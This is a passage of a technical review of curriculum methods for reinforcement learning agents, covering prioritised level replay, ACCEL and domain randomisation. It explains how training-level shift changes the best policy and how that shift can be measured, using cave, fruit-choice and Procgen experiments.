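Mead and colleagues give the example of a maze that may contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk around the door. In a small share of them, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. The researchers found that random search becomes less likely to find these mazes as the grid grows, and that replay methods fail in larger environments as a result. An agent that had to open doors in deployment might have had almost no practice at it in training.

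A designer who knows the target proportions of levels can correct for levels that appear too often or too rarely by giving them less or more influence, and can give off-target levels no influence at all. But reweighting cannot make up for levels that are absent from the data.

### Why high scores can point away from the target

If scores were unrelated to the moss and lava pattern, selecting high-scoring levels would keep the share of target caves about the same as in the generator's output. There is reason to expect a worse result, because a level that breaks the pattern surprises an agent that has learned it.

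Suppose an agent has begun to associate moss with the exit and lava with dead ends. In a target cave, it sees moss, predicts a return of 0.75 and gets 0.80, an error of 0.05. In another cave, it sees lava and predicts 0.10, but finds the exit beside the lava and gets 0.80, an error of 0.70. The second cave therefore scores much higher, and the gap widens as the agent becomes more confident of the pattern.

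The cave scores high under each of the usual formulas. The original PLR score averages the absolute errors. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* offers two alternatives that approximate regret more closely. Positive value loss counts only the steps where the outcome exceeded the prediction, as it did here. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's current prediction from its best return so far in the level, which also gives 0.70 if that best return was 0.80.

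All three scores depend on the agent reaching the exit at least occasionally. If it avoids lava so reliably that it never finds the exit, it learns to expect no reward and receives none, so the scores stay low. True regret would still be high, because another policy could reach the exit. Mead and colleagues criticise positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo for this reason. They argue that, in practice, both scores tend to select levels that the agent already solves most of the time and miss the hardest ones.

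The process could correct itself if the generator proposed plenty of caves with lava beside the exit and plenty that follow the target pattern. As the agent trained on the lava caves, they would stop being surprising, and the target-pattern caves should then start to score higher. But if only one proposal in several hundred fits the target, few such caves are available to score highly.

The mechanism is plausible, but the cave experiments don't isolate it, because random proposals and edits would produce many off-target caves even if the scores didn't favor them. Garcin and colleagues report that agents trained with robust PLR and ACCEL learned to solve levels but learned a different task from the intended one, which is consistent with the mechanism.

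Unsolvable levels are easier to exclude, because the agent's predictions there fall to zero and the error disappears. When a scoring formula doesn't exclude these levels on its own, designers can add a rule that does. Mead and colleagues propose a score for finding levels where the agent did worse than it could have, but impossible levels can also score highly when the value estimates are too optimistic. They fix this by setting the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

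No similar fix is available for irrelevant levels, because an episode in a cave with lava beside the exit yields similar numbers to one in a hard target cave. Changing the formula doesn't help if it still uses only the agent's own experience. Yuan and colleagues, for example, score a level by how much a provisional training update on it changes the agent's parameters. This may well be a better measure of how much the agent learns from a level, but the agent can also learn a lot from irrelevant levels.

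### A distribution that moves during training

All these methods except DR respond to the agent's results, so the training distribution moves as the agent improves. Jiang and colleagues observed this on two MiniGrid tasks whose levels are graded by difficulty. PLR had no access to the grades, but it sampled harder levels more often as training went on. On the harder task, this shift began after about 4,000 updates. Parker-Holder and colleagues found that the share of extremely challenging terrains in ACCEL's buffer kept rising in a two-legged walking task.

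The distance from the target can change in a different pattern. Garcin and colleagues report that in the caves, most of the drift appeared early in training, and the distance then stayed fairly stable.

The agent affects the levels, and the levels in turn shape the agent. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in Kinetix, a suite of physics tasks in three sizes, in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. They trained most agents for two billion steps and tracked both the agents' returns and the condition of their neural networks.

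PLR earned higher returns than DR, but its networks looked less healthy. For instance, their value estimates were worse at ranking situations from bad to good. In the largest tasks, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent seldom solved and that offered little to learn from by another measure, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. This measure peaks when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always or never succeeds. One possible explanation is that an unhealthy network can no longer benefit from levels that keep getting high priority because of its own errors.

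To test whether the network's condition matters, the researchers kept PLR's rule and changed how the agent learns. They capped the size of the value network's parameters and had the network predict a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. Returns rose at all three sizes.

The levels changed too, although the rule for choosing them was the same. Priority scores fell and episodes became shorter, while the replayed levels had about as many shapes as before. Learnability, measured by p(1 − p), stayed about the same in the small tasks, rose in the medium ones and fell late in training in the large ones.

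Two agents trained under the same PLR rule can end up with different training distributions because one learns more steadily than the other. A method's name and settings therefore don't determine what an agent trained on, and a comparison between curriculum methods may partly reflect differences between the learners.

The study doesn't show how much the loop contributes to poor learning. The same changes to the agent also helped under DR, where the level distribution doesn't depend on the agent, so much of the benefit probably comes from better learning rather than better levels. The experiments cover one simulator and one learning algorithm, and the researchers don't claim to have identified the cause of the decline. They recommend that evaluations separately report the levels a method produced and the rule that produced them.

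## When does a shift in levels change what the agent ought to do?

A large shift between the training and target distributions can leave the best policy unchanged, while a small one can sometimes reverse it. Whether a shift changes the best policy depends largely on whether the agent can tell, from what it has seen so far, which level it is in. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. In supervised learning, covariate shift means that some inputs are more or less common in use than in training. They count a shift as problematic only if there is some history after which the best policy differs between the training and target distributions.

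### When the level frequencies cancel out

Take an agent partway through an episode, and write τ for its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Its expected return from here on is an average over the levels it might be in:

V_p(π | τ) = Σ p(x | τ) V_x(π | τ), summed over all levels x

Here V_x(π | τ) is the return still to come if the level is x. The weight p(x | τ) is the posterior probability of level x, which Bayes' rule gives as

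p(x | τ) = p(x) P(τ | x) / Σ p(y) P(τ | y), summed over all levels y

P(τ | x) is the probability of the history τ in level x. The target distribution p(x) is the prior, the probability of each level before the agent has seen anything. Training on P_Λ replaces p(x) with P_Λ(x) but doesn't change V_x(π | τ) or P(τ | x), because each concerns a single level and doesn't depend on how common that level is.

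Now suppose that the history could have arisen in only one level, x*. Then P(τ | x) is zero for every other level, and the posterior probability of x* is

p(x*) P(τ | x*) / p(x*) P(τ | x*) = 1

The prior cancels. If x* makes up 70% of deployment levels and 1% of training levels, the agent should still do the same thing after this history. The history doesn't have to be likely in x*, only possible. (The 2022 paper has a slip here, setting the likelihood to 1, which Jiang corrects in the thesis version.)

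If several levels fit the history, the prior no longer cancels. Jiang and colleagues call a parameter aleatoric, for a given history, if the agent can't work out its value from that history. This may be because the environment is random, or because finding out would not be worthwhile. A parameter can stop being aleatoric during an episode, as the contents of a locked room do when the agent opens the door.

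It helps to compare two levels that both fit the history:

p(x | τ) / p(y | τ) = [p(x) / p(y)] × [P(τ | x) / P(τ | y)]

A shift in levels can change what the agent should do only if it changes the relative frequency of levels the agent can't yet tell apart. For example, if a curriculum makes night-time levels ten times as common as they are among the target levels, an agent that can see whether it is dark has no reason to act differently, as long as the mix of levels within night and within day stays the same.

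Even an aleatoric shift does not always change the best action. The same action may be best in every level that fits the history, or the shift may be too small to change which action is best.

### Levels that one distribution leaves out

The cancellation also requires training to include x*. If P_Λ(x*) is zero, the calculation above becomes zero divided by zero, and the training objective does not constrain what the agent does after a history that occurs only in x*. The agent may still act sensibly by generalising from similar levels, but the argument does not guarantee it. Jiang and colleagues therefore assume that the training and target distributions give positive probability to the same levels (shared support), and they do not address cases where this assumption fails.

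Off-target levels can also break the condition. They don't affect the best policy if the history rules them out. But a history that fits only one target level may also fit many off-target levels, and an agent trained on those has to take them into account.

Shared support is a weaker condition than it may sound, because any positive probability is enough, however small. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, discuss a similar requirement, informally called a "grain of truth". Over a very long run of decisions, a learner that starts with the wrong prior can recover as long as it gave the true environment some probability, because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. They contrast this with a news website that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. An agent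 that makes one irreversible choice per episode has even less time to correct its assumptions.

### The apple and the banana

Jiang and colleagues built a task, Stochastic Fruit Choice, around such a choice. The agent crosses up to eight rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent cannot observe which. Eating either ends the episode. The correct fruit earns a reward of 3 if it is the apple and 10 if it is the banana, while the wrong fruit earns nothing.

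If the apple is right with probability a, an agent that reaches the last room can expect 3a from the apple and 10(1 − a) from the banana. These are equal when 3a = 10 − 10a, so the threshold is a = 10/13, or about 0.77.

| Probability that the apple is right | Expected return from the apple | Expected return from the banana | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.0 | Banana |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | Banana |
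| 0.7 (at deployment) | 2.1 | 3.0 | Banana |
| 10/13 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Apple |

At deployment, the apple is the right choice 70% of the time, but the agent should always eat the banana because its reward is so much larger. Suppose a curriculum raises the apple's share to 80% during training. Eating the apple then has an expected reward 0.4 higher than eating the banana, and an agent that learns the best policy for the training levels will average 2.1 per episode at deployment instead of 3.0. The shift of ten percentage points reduces its expected reward at deployment by 30%.

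A curriculum that lowered the share from 70% to 30% would cause a shift four times as large but do no harm, because the banana would remain the better choice. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its harm unless one also knows the share at which the better choice changes.

A method that selects levels with high regret tends to push the share of apple levels across the threshold. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and zero in banana levels, so the method selects apple levels. Once these are common enough, the agent does better by switching to the apple. Its regret is then 10 in banana levels, so the method may start selecting those instead.

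### What happened in the experiment

The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps with three methods, ten runs each. Domain randomisation (DR) drew every level from the target distribution, so the apple was right 70% of the time. Robust PLR also drew its new levels from the target distribution but replayed those with high estimated regret. A grounded version of robust PLR could still choose how many rooms the agent faced, but drew the right fruit afresh with the apple's probability fixed at 0.7. (This simple fix is equivalent here to the researchers' more general method, SAMPLR, which they also tested on icy roads.)

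DR levelled off at a mean return of about 1.0, a third of the optimum. It trained on the right distribution, so shift can't explain the shortfall. The difficulty of the rooms is a likelier cause. In only 250 steps, the agent has to kick locked doors until they open, which takes a random number of kicks, and it loses health if it kicks the walls instead. A curriculum that adds rooms gradually should help.

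Robust PLR did worst, even though it had a curriculum. The share of apple levels swung widely during training, as expected from the regret argument, and neither robust PLR nor DR produced agents that consistently ate the banana. The grounded version did best. Its agents solved levels with more rooms, and those that reached the fruit learned to choose the banana.

Robust PLR's performance dropped less in repeat experiments where the apple was right 50% or 30% of the time. Choosing the apple in those cases would lose far more reward (3.5 or 6.1 per episode, according to the table), but the curriculum would also have to shift the distribution much further to make the agent choose it. The damage was greatest near the threshold, where the two choices are worth almost the same.

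The comparison between the two versions of PLR is good evidence that control over the hidden fruit caused the harm, because that was the difference between them. It is a less direct test of the calculation in the table, which assumes that the training distribution settles at 80% and that the agent learns the best response. The PLR agent faced a training distribution that kept changing, which probably made it harder to learn any consistent choice.

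### A limit on the loss

The same reasoning gives a general limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising for the wrong distribution. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − P_Λ(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no levels in common. For the fruit, it is ½(|0.7 − 0.8| + |0.3 − 0.2|) = 0.1.

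Suppose that every return lies in a range of width R. Changing the distribution moves a probability of TV from some levels to others, and each unit of probability moved can change the average by at most R. So any fixed policy's average return changes by at most R × TV. Let π_p be the best policy for the target and π_Λ the best policy for the training distribution, and write J_p and J_Λ for the average return under each distribution. Then:

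1. J_p(π_p) ≤ J_Λ(π_p) + R × TV, because the policy is the same on both sides and only the distribution changes.
2. J_Λ(π_p) ≤ J_Λ(π_Λ), because π_Λ is the best policy for the training distribution.
3. J_Λ(π_Λ) ≤ J_p(π_Λ) + R × TV, by changing the distribution back.

Together these give

J_p(π_p) − J_p(π_Λ) ≤ 2R × TV

In the fruit task, returns run from 0 to 10, so the limit is 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2.0, and the actual loss is 0.9. The loss could reach the limit only if one policy beat another by 10 in some levels and lost to it by 10 in others, a swing of 20. The banana beats the apple by 10 in some levels and loses by 3 in others, a swing of 13, so a shift of 0.1 changes its advantage by 1.3, from 0.9 ahead to 0.4 behind.

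Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, prove a version of this result for an agent that optimises for an estimated distribution of tasks. They use the full sum of absolute differences instead of half, so their limit is twice as large, at 4.0 for the fruit.

Both results assume that the agent finds the best policy for its training distribution. Simchowitz and colleagues study Thompson sampling, a common rule that doesn't do this. At each step, it draws one possible environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Over H steps, with rewards differing by at most B between the best and worst actions, using the wrong prior lowers its total reward by at most 2H² × TV × B. The total reward over H steps spans about HB, so this bound is H times looser than the one for an optimal policy. They also construct cases where the loss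 does grow with H², so the extra factor of H isn't just a weakness of the proof.

These limits are most useful for small shifts. No policy can lose more than R, so the limit 2R × TV gives no new information once TV reaches one half. In the earlier invented example with four families of caves, TV is 0.55. If we count individual caves instead of families, TV is almost always close to 1, because a buffer omits nearly all target levels. Grouping caves into families gives a more sensible number, but only if the agent does about equally well on all the caves within a family.

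### What this means for the caves

In the caves, uncertainty about the exit's location is aleatoric for most of the episode. Suppose the agent reaches a fork with moss on one side and lava on the other. The exit is on the moss side 80% of the time in target caves, 20% in caves with the reversed pattern, and 50% in caves with scattered tiles. Assume this view is equally likely in all three families, and that the agent earns 0.9 if it picks the correct side first and 0.6 if it has to turn back. (These numbers are invented too.) At deployment, trying the moss side first earns 0.84 on average, and trying the lava side first earns 0.66.

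If training consists of target caves with share w, reversed caves with share r, and scattered caves for the rest, the exit is on the moss side with probability

0.8w + 0.2r + 0.5(1 − w − r) = 0.5 + 0.3(w − r)

So the moss side is the better choice in training only if target caves outnumber reversed ones. The scattered caves favour neither side, but they shrink the average difference between the two. With 1% target caves and 3% reversed caves, the lava side is better by less than 0.004 per episode, and an agent that acted on that difference would lose 0.18 at deployment. A real agent would probably not detect such a small difference. It would more likely learn to ignore moss and lava as clues, which would earn 0.75 if it picked a side at random.

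More exploration does little to resolve the uncertainty. The agent finds out for certain whether moss marked the exit only when it sees the exit. By then the information is of little use, because walking to the exit is right in every family of caves, and the frequencies of the families hardly matter.

The agent might be able to distinguish some off-target caves from target caves by their layout. With memory, it could in principle learn one rule for the open rooms that DR generates and another for the corridors of the target caves, and by the posterior argument the open rooms would then be harmless. But an agent trained only on DR caves has hardly ever seen a cave with corridors, so shared support fails for practical purposes. Even if the agent recognises that a cave is unfamiliar, it still doesn't know where the exit is.

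### Goals that the agent can see

Jiang and colleagues note that curriculum-induced covariate shift doesn't occur when the agent observes its goal, as the instruction-following agents described earlier do. The goal is in the history from the first step, so its posterior probability is 1 under any prior that includes it. A curriculum can therefore set distant goals much more often than they occur at deployment without changing the best route to a nearby goal.

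If a sign in the last room showed the right fruit, the agent could follow it and would earn 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 on average at deployment. The share of apple levels in training would then not affect the best policy.

This applies only to what the agent observes. An instruction to find the ball reveals the goal but not the ball's location. If balls tend to be behind red doors at deployment but not in training, the agent can still learn to search in the wrong places.

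### Why a harmless shift can still hurt

So far we have asked which policy is best, assuming the agent can represent it and has enough practice to find it. Real agents, however, have finite networks and finite training.

Suppose an agent can see whether its cave is small or large, but its network can represent only one search rule. As in the earlier example of average returns, rule A earns 0.9 in small caves and 0.3 in large ones. Rule B earns 0.6 in both. A bigger network would use A in small caves and B in large ones, whatever their frequencies. The small network must use the same rule in both, so the better rule depends on how common each size is. If nine caves in ten are small at deployment, A averages 0.84 and is the better rule. If only three in ten are small in training, A averages 0.48 there, so the agent will learn B and earn 0.24 less per episode at deployment than it would with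 A.

Statisticians have studied the same issue in supervised learning. They can correct for a shift by importance weighting, which gives more influence to training examples that will be more common in use than they were in training. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews results showing that simple parametric models don't need the correction if they can represent the true relationship. If they can't, standard training finds the best fit for the training distribution, which may be very different from the best fit for the target.

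A simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) shows how this problem differs from the fruit problem. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. A cubic model flexible enough for the data did as well without the importance weighting correction as with it. Under target shift, the quantity being predicted changes in frequency, so the same input can call for a different answer. Leaving out the correction then gave much larger errors, both for the cubic model and for a quadratic model that was too simple. The hidden fruit problem resembles target shift, despite the name Jiang and colleagues gave it, because the last room looks the same as before but the best response to it has changed, so a larger network would not help.

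Limited practice matters as well as limited capacity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a mismatch coefficient to describe how hard it is to train a policy by gradual improvement. The coefficient is the largest value, across all states, of how often a policy visits a state when it starts from the situations of interest, divided by how often training starts in that state. As *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out for a closely related measure, the ratio is finite only if training covers every state that matters. By analogy, a type of cave that makes up 10% of deployment but 0.1% of training has a ratio of 100. Shared support holds, and the agent may be able to recognise the cave at once, but it could still need a very long time to learn what to do there.

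Miner, the Procgen game in which prioritised level replay (PLR) lowered the agent's average return, looks like an example. Most of its 200 training levels were easy to tell apart: the classifier that predicts the current level was right 92% of the time after uniform sampling and 86% after PLR. By the posterior argument, reweighting such levels should barely change the best policy. Yet Garcin and colleagues report an average score of 11.3 on the 200 levels after PLR, compared with 12.6 after uniform sampling. The PLR agent did about as well on its own mix of levels as the uniform agent did on an even mix, so it had apparently become good at the levels it practised most at the expense of the others. Miner isn't typical, since PLR raised the average training score across all 16 games.

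In their cave experiments, Garcin and colleagues found that off-target levels were particularly harmful early in training. The order of the training levels does not affect which policy is best, so this harm must come from how the agent learns.

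## How much does training on the wrong levels cost, and how can the shift be recognised?

The cave experiment by Garcin and colleagues most directly measures how much training on the wrong levels hurts performance. They changed only how the agent got its training levels. They made 512 caves from the target distribution for training and another 2,048 from the same distribution for testing. Every agent had the same small network with memory, used the same learning algorithm, and trained for 27,000 updates.

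Uniform sampling and prioritised level replay (PLR) could use only the 512 given caves. Domain randomisation (DR), robust PLR and ACCEL generated their own caves and did not use the given ones. The researchers also ran a version of ACCEL whose buffer started with the given caves, so that its editor had good caves to edit.

They also tested all the agents on two harder sets. The first was the 448 edge cases, where moss is much sparser and the layouts come from new patterns. The second was 216 large caves of 45×45 tiles, each nine times the area of a training cave. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

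| Training method | Held-out caves | Held-out caves solved | Edge cases | Large caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 79% ± 3 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 77% ± 2 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| ACCEL, started from the given caves | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 57% ± 20 | 0.34 ± 0.17 | 0.10 ± 0.11 |
| DR | 0.38 ± 0.22 | 49% ± 26 | 0.37 ± 0.21 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| ACCEL | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 36% ± 19 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
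| Robust PLR | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 29% ± 8 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

On ordinary held-out caves, four methods that generated levels scored 27% to 64% below uniform sampling. They had an unlimited supply of caves and the uniform agent had only 512, so they lost much more by training on the wrong caves than they gained from variety. The best held-out score in the study (0.82) came from a method that generates caves from a model of the given ones, so generating levels is not a problem in itself.

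Some of these differences are much firmer than others. Assuming five runs per method, robust PLR fell short of uniform sampling by about 14 standard errors and ACCEL by about six, so chance is not a serious explanation for either. DR and the ACCEL version that started from the given caves fell short by only two to three standard errors, because their runs varied so much. (The results tables give five runs per method, but an appendix on the set-up says three. With three, all of these figures would shrink by about a fifth.)

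### Sparser moss and larger caves

Training on the given caves loses its advantage on the edge cases. Uniform sampling drops from 0.67 to 0.32, while DR scores 0.37, about the same as on ordinary caves. We would expect DR's score to hold steady if its agent never learned to follow moss, since thinning out the moss wouldn't affect it. The uniform agent loses a cue it relied on, but it may also have overfitted to the four layout patterns in its training caves, and the edge cases don't separate the two explanations.

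The performance lost to a shift therefore depends on how closely the deployment levels resemble the given levels. Based on these results, someone who expects mostly unusual caves has little reason to prefer uniform sampling over DR, but still has reason to avoid robust PLR, which came last on every set.

The large caves are less informative about shift, because every method in the table did badly there. DR solved the most, at 16%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Garcin and colleagues note that caves of this size are hard even for people.

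### Why the generalisation gap misses the problem

The usual check on an agent's training is the generalisation gap between given and held-out levels. In the caves, this gap was 0.25 for uniform sampling and 0.24 for PLR, but 0.00 for DR, −0.01 for robust PLR and −0.02 for ACCEL. By this measure alone, DR, robust PLR and ACCEL look best, although they had the lowest held-out scores.

ACCEL's agents did about equally badly on the given caves (0.27) and the held-out ones (0.29). The gap was almost bound to be small, because DR, robust PLR and ordinary ACCEL never trained on the given caves. For their agents, the given and held-out caves are two samples of unfamiliar levels from one distribution, so any difference between the two averages is due to chance.

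The mutual-information bound has the same weakness, since it limits only the difference between two averages, not how high either one is. An agent that ignored everything it saw would carry no information about which level it was in, so the bound would guarantee a gap of zero even though the agent would escape from very few caves.

### The shift gap

Garcin and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the shift gap:

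shift gap = Σ P_Λ(i) V_i(π) − (1/|L|) Σ V_i(π)

The first sum runs over the levels in the training buffer, each weighted by how often the agent trains on it. The second runs over the given levels L, all weighted equally. The result measures how much better the agent does on the levels it trained on than on the levels it was supposed to learn from. Computing it requires no held-out levels, which helps when target levels are scarce.

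The second term uses the given levels as its reference because, with held-out levels, an agent that sampled the given levels uniformly would have a shift gap equal to its generalisation gap, even though it has no shift by definition.

With this choice, the two gaps can be added together. The shift gap is the agent's score on its own training levels minus its score on the given levels, and the generalisation gap is its score on the given levels minus its score on the held-out levels. In the table below, the first column is the shift gap plus the score on the given caves. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

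| Training method | Own training caves | Shift gap | Given caves | Generalisation gap | Held-out caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| PLR | 0.85 | −0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| ACCEL, started from the given caves | 0.81 | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| DR | 0.53 | 0.16 ± 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| ACCEL | 0.93 | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
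| Robust PLR | 0.42 | 0.18 ± 0.45 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

ACCEL is the clearest case. Its agents scored about 0.93 on the caves they trained on, as high as the uniform agents did on theirs, and then 0.27 on the given caves. They had learned something well, but it was a different task. In the earlier version of this research, Garcin and colleagues called the failure over-generalisation, meaning that the agent learns to solve levels that are incompatible with the target task. (ACCEL's own caves may also have been easier, so the 0.93 doesn't establish that the two groups of agents were equally skilled.)

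The evidence is much weaker for robust PLR. The researchers put it in the same category as ACCEL, but its shift gap of 0.18 has a standard deviation of 0.45, so some runs could easily have had no gap or a negative one. Its implied score of 0.42 on its own caves is also not very good. Perhaps some runs mastered their own levels and others learned little. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened, but they clearly show that the agents did badly on the target levels.

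DR has a similar problem. Its shift gap was low for most of training and then rose sharply towards the end. An agent that had learned almost nothing would also have a low shift gap, because it would do badly everywhere.

An agent can also have a low shift gap and still do poorly on the target levels, because the measure compares levels that may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 on its own levels, where the best possible score is 0.6, and 0.5 on target levels, where 0.9 is achievable. Its shift gap is zero, yet it falls far short of what is possible on the target levels. PLR's gap is slightly negative, which could be noise, but could also mean that its training levels are harder than the target levels, since PLR concentrates on the given caves that its agent finds hardest to predict. Garcin and colleagues point out that the measure relies on normalising scores across levels,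 which requires some idea of what a good score in each level would be.

It therefore helps to look at the scores themselves as well as the gaps. An agent that does well on the given levels and badly on held-out ones has overfitted. If it does badly on both the given and held-out levels but well on the levels it trained on, the training levels were probably the wrong ones. If it does badly even on the levels it trained on, those levels may be too hard or its network may have stopped learning.

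The simplest warning sign is a low score on the target levels compared with that of an agent trained directly on them. In the caves, agents trained directly on the target levels score 0.92 or more, while those trained on the wrong levels score 0.56 or less. Anyone with a few hundred target levels can make this comparison without a special measure of the shift.

### Comparing the levels themselves

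Both gaps measure the agent's performance, which depends on both what it practised on and how well it learned. Garcin and colleagues also compared the caves directly. For each cave, they calculated how often each type of tile occurs at each walking distance from the exit. They averaged these frequencies over the training caves, weighted by the training distribution, and over the 512 given caves, weighted equally. This gives two distributions, P and Q, over combinations of tile type and distance.

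They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / M(k) ), summed over all combinations k

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 1 when they have nothing in common.

A simplified example with only moss and two distances, near the exit and far from it, gives a feel for the scale. In this example, 80% of moss in the target caves is near the exit. If the training caves scatter moss evenly, so that half of it is near the exit, the divergence is 0.07. If they reverse the target pattern, so that only 20% is near the exit, the divergence is 0.28. The full measure has many more combinations, so its values aren't comparable with these, but it responds to changes of this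 kind.

| Training method | Divergence from the given caves | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0 (by definition) | 0.67 |
| PLR | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.68 |
| ACCEL, started from the given caves | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.49 |
| ACCEL | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.29 |
| DR | 0.42 ± 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.24 |

Excluding uniform sampling, ranking the methods by divergence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by test score, with only ACCEL and DR out of place. The paper reports that this relationship seems to hold throughout training. Uniform sampling is an exception because it has no divergence but still overfits to its 512 caves, so a perfect match to the target isn't enough if there are too few levels.

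Divergence measured at one moment doesn't distinguish between too much weight on a few good levels and a buffer full of bad ones. PLR and the ACCEL version that started from the given caves both have a divergence of 0.29, but one scored 0.68 on held-out caves and the other 0.49. The researchers were surprised that PLR's divergence was so high, given that it only plays the given caves. Its settings may explain this. At any moment, roughly 70% of PLR's draws go to a single cave, whose tiles will rarely match the average of 512 caves. A minute later, most draws go to a different cave. Measured over a longer stretch of training, PLR's divergence would presumably be lower, while ACCEL's edited caves would still be the wrong sort of cave.

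This measure also requires knowing which features to compare. Garcin and colleagues could choose tile type and distance to the exit because they had written the rule about moss and lava. Someone who only counted lava tiles would find no difference between a target cave and one with the pattern reversed.

Still, cruder checks would have revealed the shift here. The researchers also tracked the length of the shortest route to the exit, the density of moss and the density of lava. Among the methods in the table that don't simply sample uniformly, only PLR stayed fairly close to the given caves on all three measures. These checks require no theory about what the cues mean, so they are a sensible first step when a sample of target levels is available. Passing them would prove little, for the same reason that counting lava proves little.

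### When changing the weights helps

On a fixed set of levels, PLR changes only how often each level is sampled, and in Procgen this did more good than harm. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested them on 1,000 levels outside the training set. With scores scaled so that uniform sampling averaged 100% in every game, PLR averaged 130%.

Large gains in a few games account for much of that average. In BigFish the score rose from 4.2 to 11.5, while in StarPilot it rose only from 26.5 to 26.9. The median improvement across the games was about 13%, which better reflects PLR's effect on a typical game.

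The researchers attribute the benefit to less memorisation. Two levels can look alike at some point but give different returns from there on. An agent's value estimate can match both returns exactly only if its network recognises which level it is in. So when the prediction error in a level becomes very small, the network has probably started to recognise that level. PLR samples such levels less often, so the agent collects less of the experience that encourages memorisation. Consistent with this explanation, the linear classifier identified the current level correctly 35% of the time after PLR, compared with 49% after uniform sampling.

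They then tried to reduce memorisation directly by prioritising levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 19% and produced the smallest generalisation gap of all the methods. But the average test score was 97%, slightly below uniform sampling, because the agents had also become much worse at their training levels (113%, against 153% for uniform sampling). The generalisation gap is misleading here even though training used no newly generated levels.

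PLR doesn't help everywhere. In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout at every step, so each level is easy to recognise however often it comes up. The classifier was right more than 60% of the time with every sampling method, and no method reduced the gap meaningfully.

### Miner and the lost benefit of more levels

In three of the 16 games, PLR gave no improvement on the test levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In Miner, one of these games, the test score with 200 training levels was no worse under PLR than under uniform sampling (9.6 compared with 9.3), so at that point the shift did no harm on unseen levels. The harm appeared when the researchers added more training levels.

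Under uniform sampling, training on more levels shrank the generalisation gap and raised test scores, as usual. Under PLR the gap also shrank, but because scores on the training levels fell, and test scores didn't improve. The PLR agents had still learned, since they did well on PLR's own mix of levels. On an even mix of the same levels, they scored lower than the uniform agents by an amount that matched the shift gap within measurement error.

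This result led Garcin and colleagues to propose the shift gap. It matters to anyone who plans to combine replay with more levels, because replay can cancel the benefit of the extra levels even if they all come from the target distribution. However, the result comes from a single game, which the researchers picked because PLR was already doing poorly in it.

### The limits of one gridworld

The caves were likely to produce a large effect because Garcin and colleagues chose a task that conflicts with others in the same simulator. The experiment is good evidence that a shift can reduce an agent's score by more than half under such conditions, but it can't show how common those conditions are.

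It also changes two things at once, because DR's caves lack both the layouts of the target caves and their pattern of moss and lava. A DR agent might do badly in a target cave because it ignores moss, or because it has never had to navigate a narrow winding passage. The divergence measure has the same ambiguity, since it counts walls at each distance along with everything else. A cleaner test would keep the target layouts and scatter only the moss and lava. Without one, we can't say how much of the loss comes from missing cues and how much from unfamiliar layouts.

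The settings are a smaller worry. The researchers took them from the original PLR and ACCEL papers, where others had tuned them on gridworlds of similar size, and didn't retune them for the caves. Better settings might narrow the differences somewhat, but they seem unlikely to raise 0.24 to 0.67, because no setting gives robust PLR any information about which caves to look for.

### Kitchens designed by people

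Studies that train on generated levels and test on levels made by people are the best place to look for independent evidence. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2024) did this with a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. They have to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the soup for a reward of 20. The training kitchens had up to 15 walls placed by a generator, plus one or two of each necessary item. The test kitchens were five layouts designed by people, and nothing about them influenced the training.

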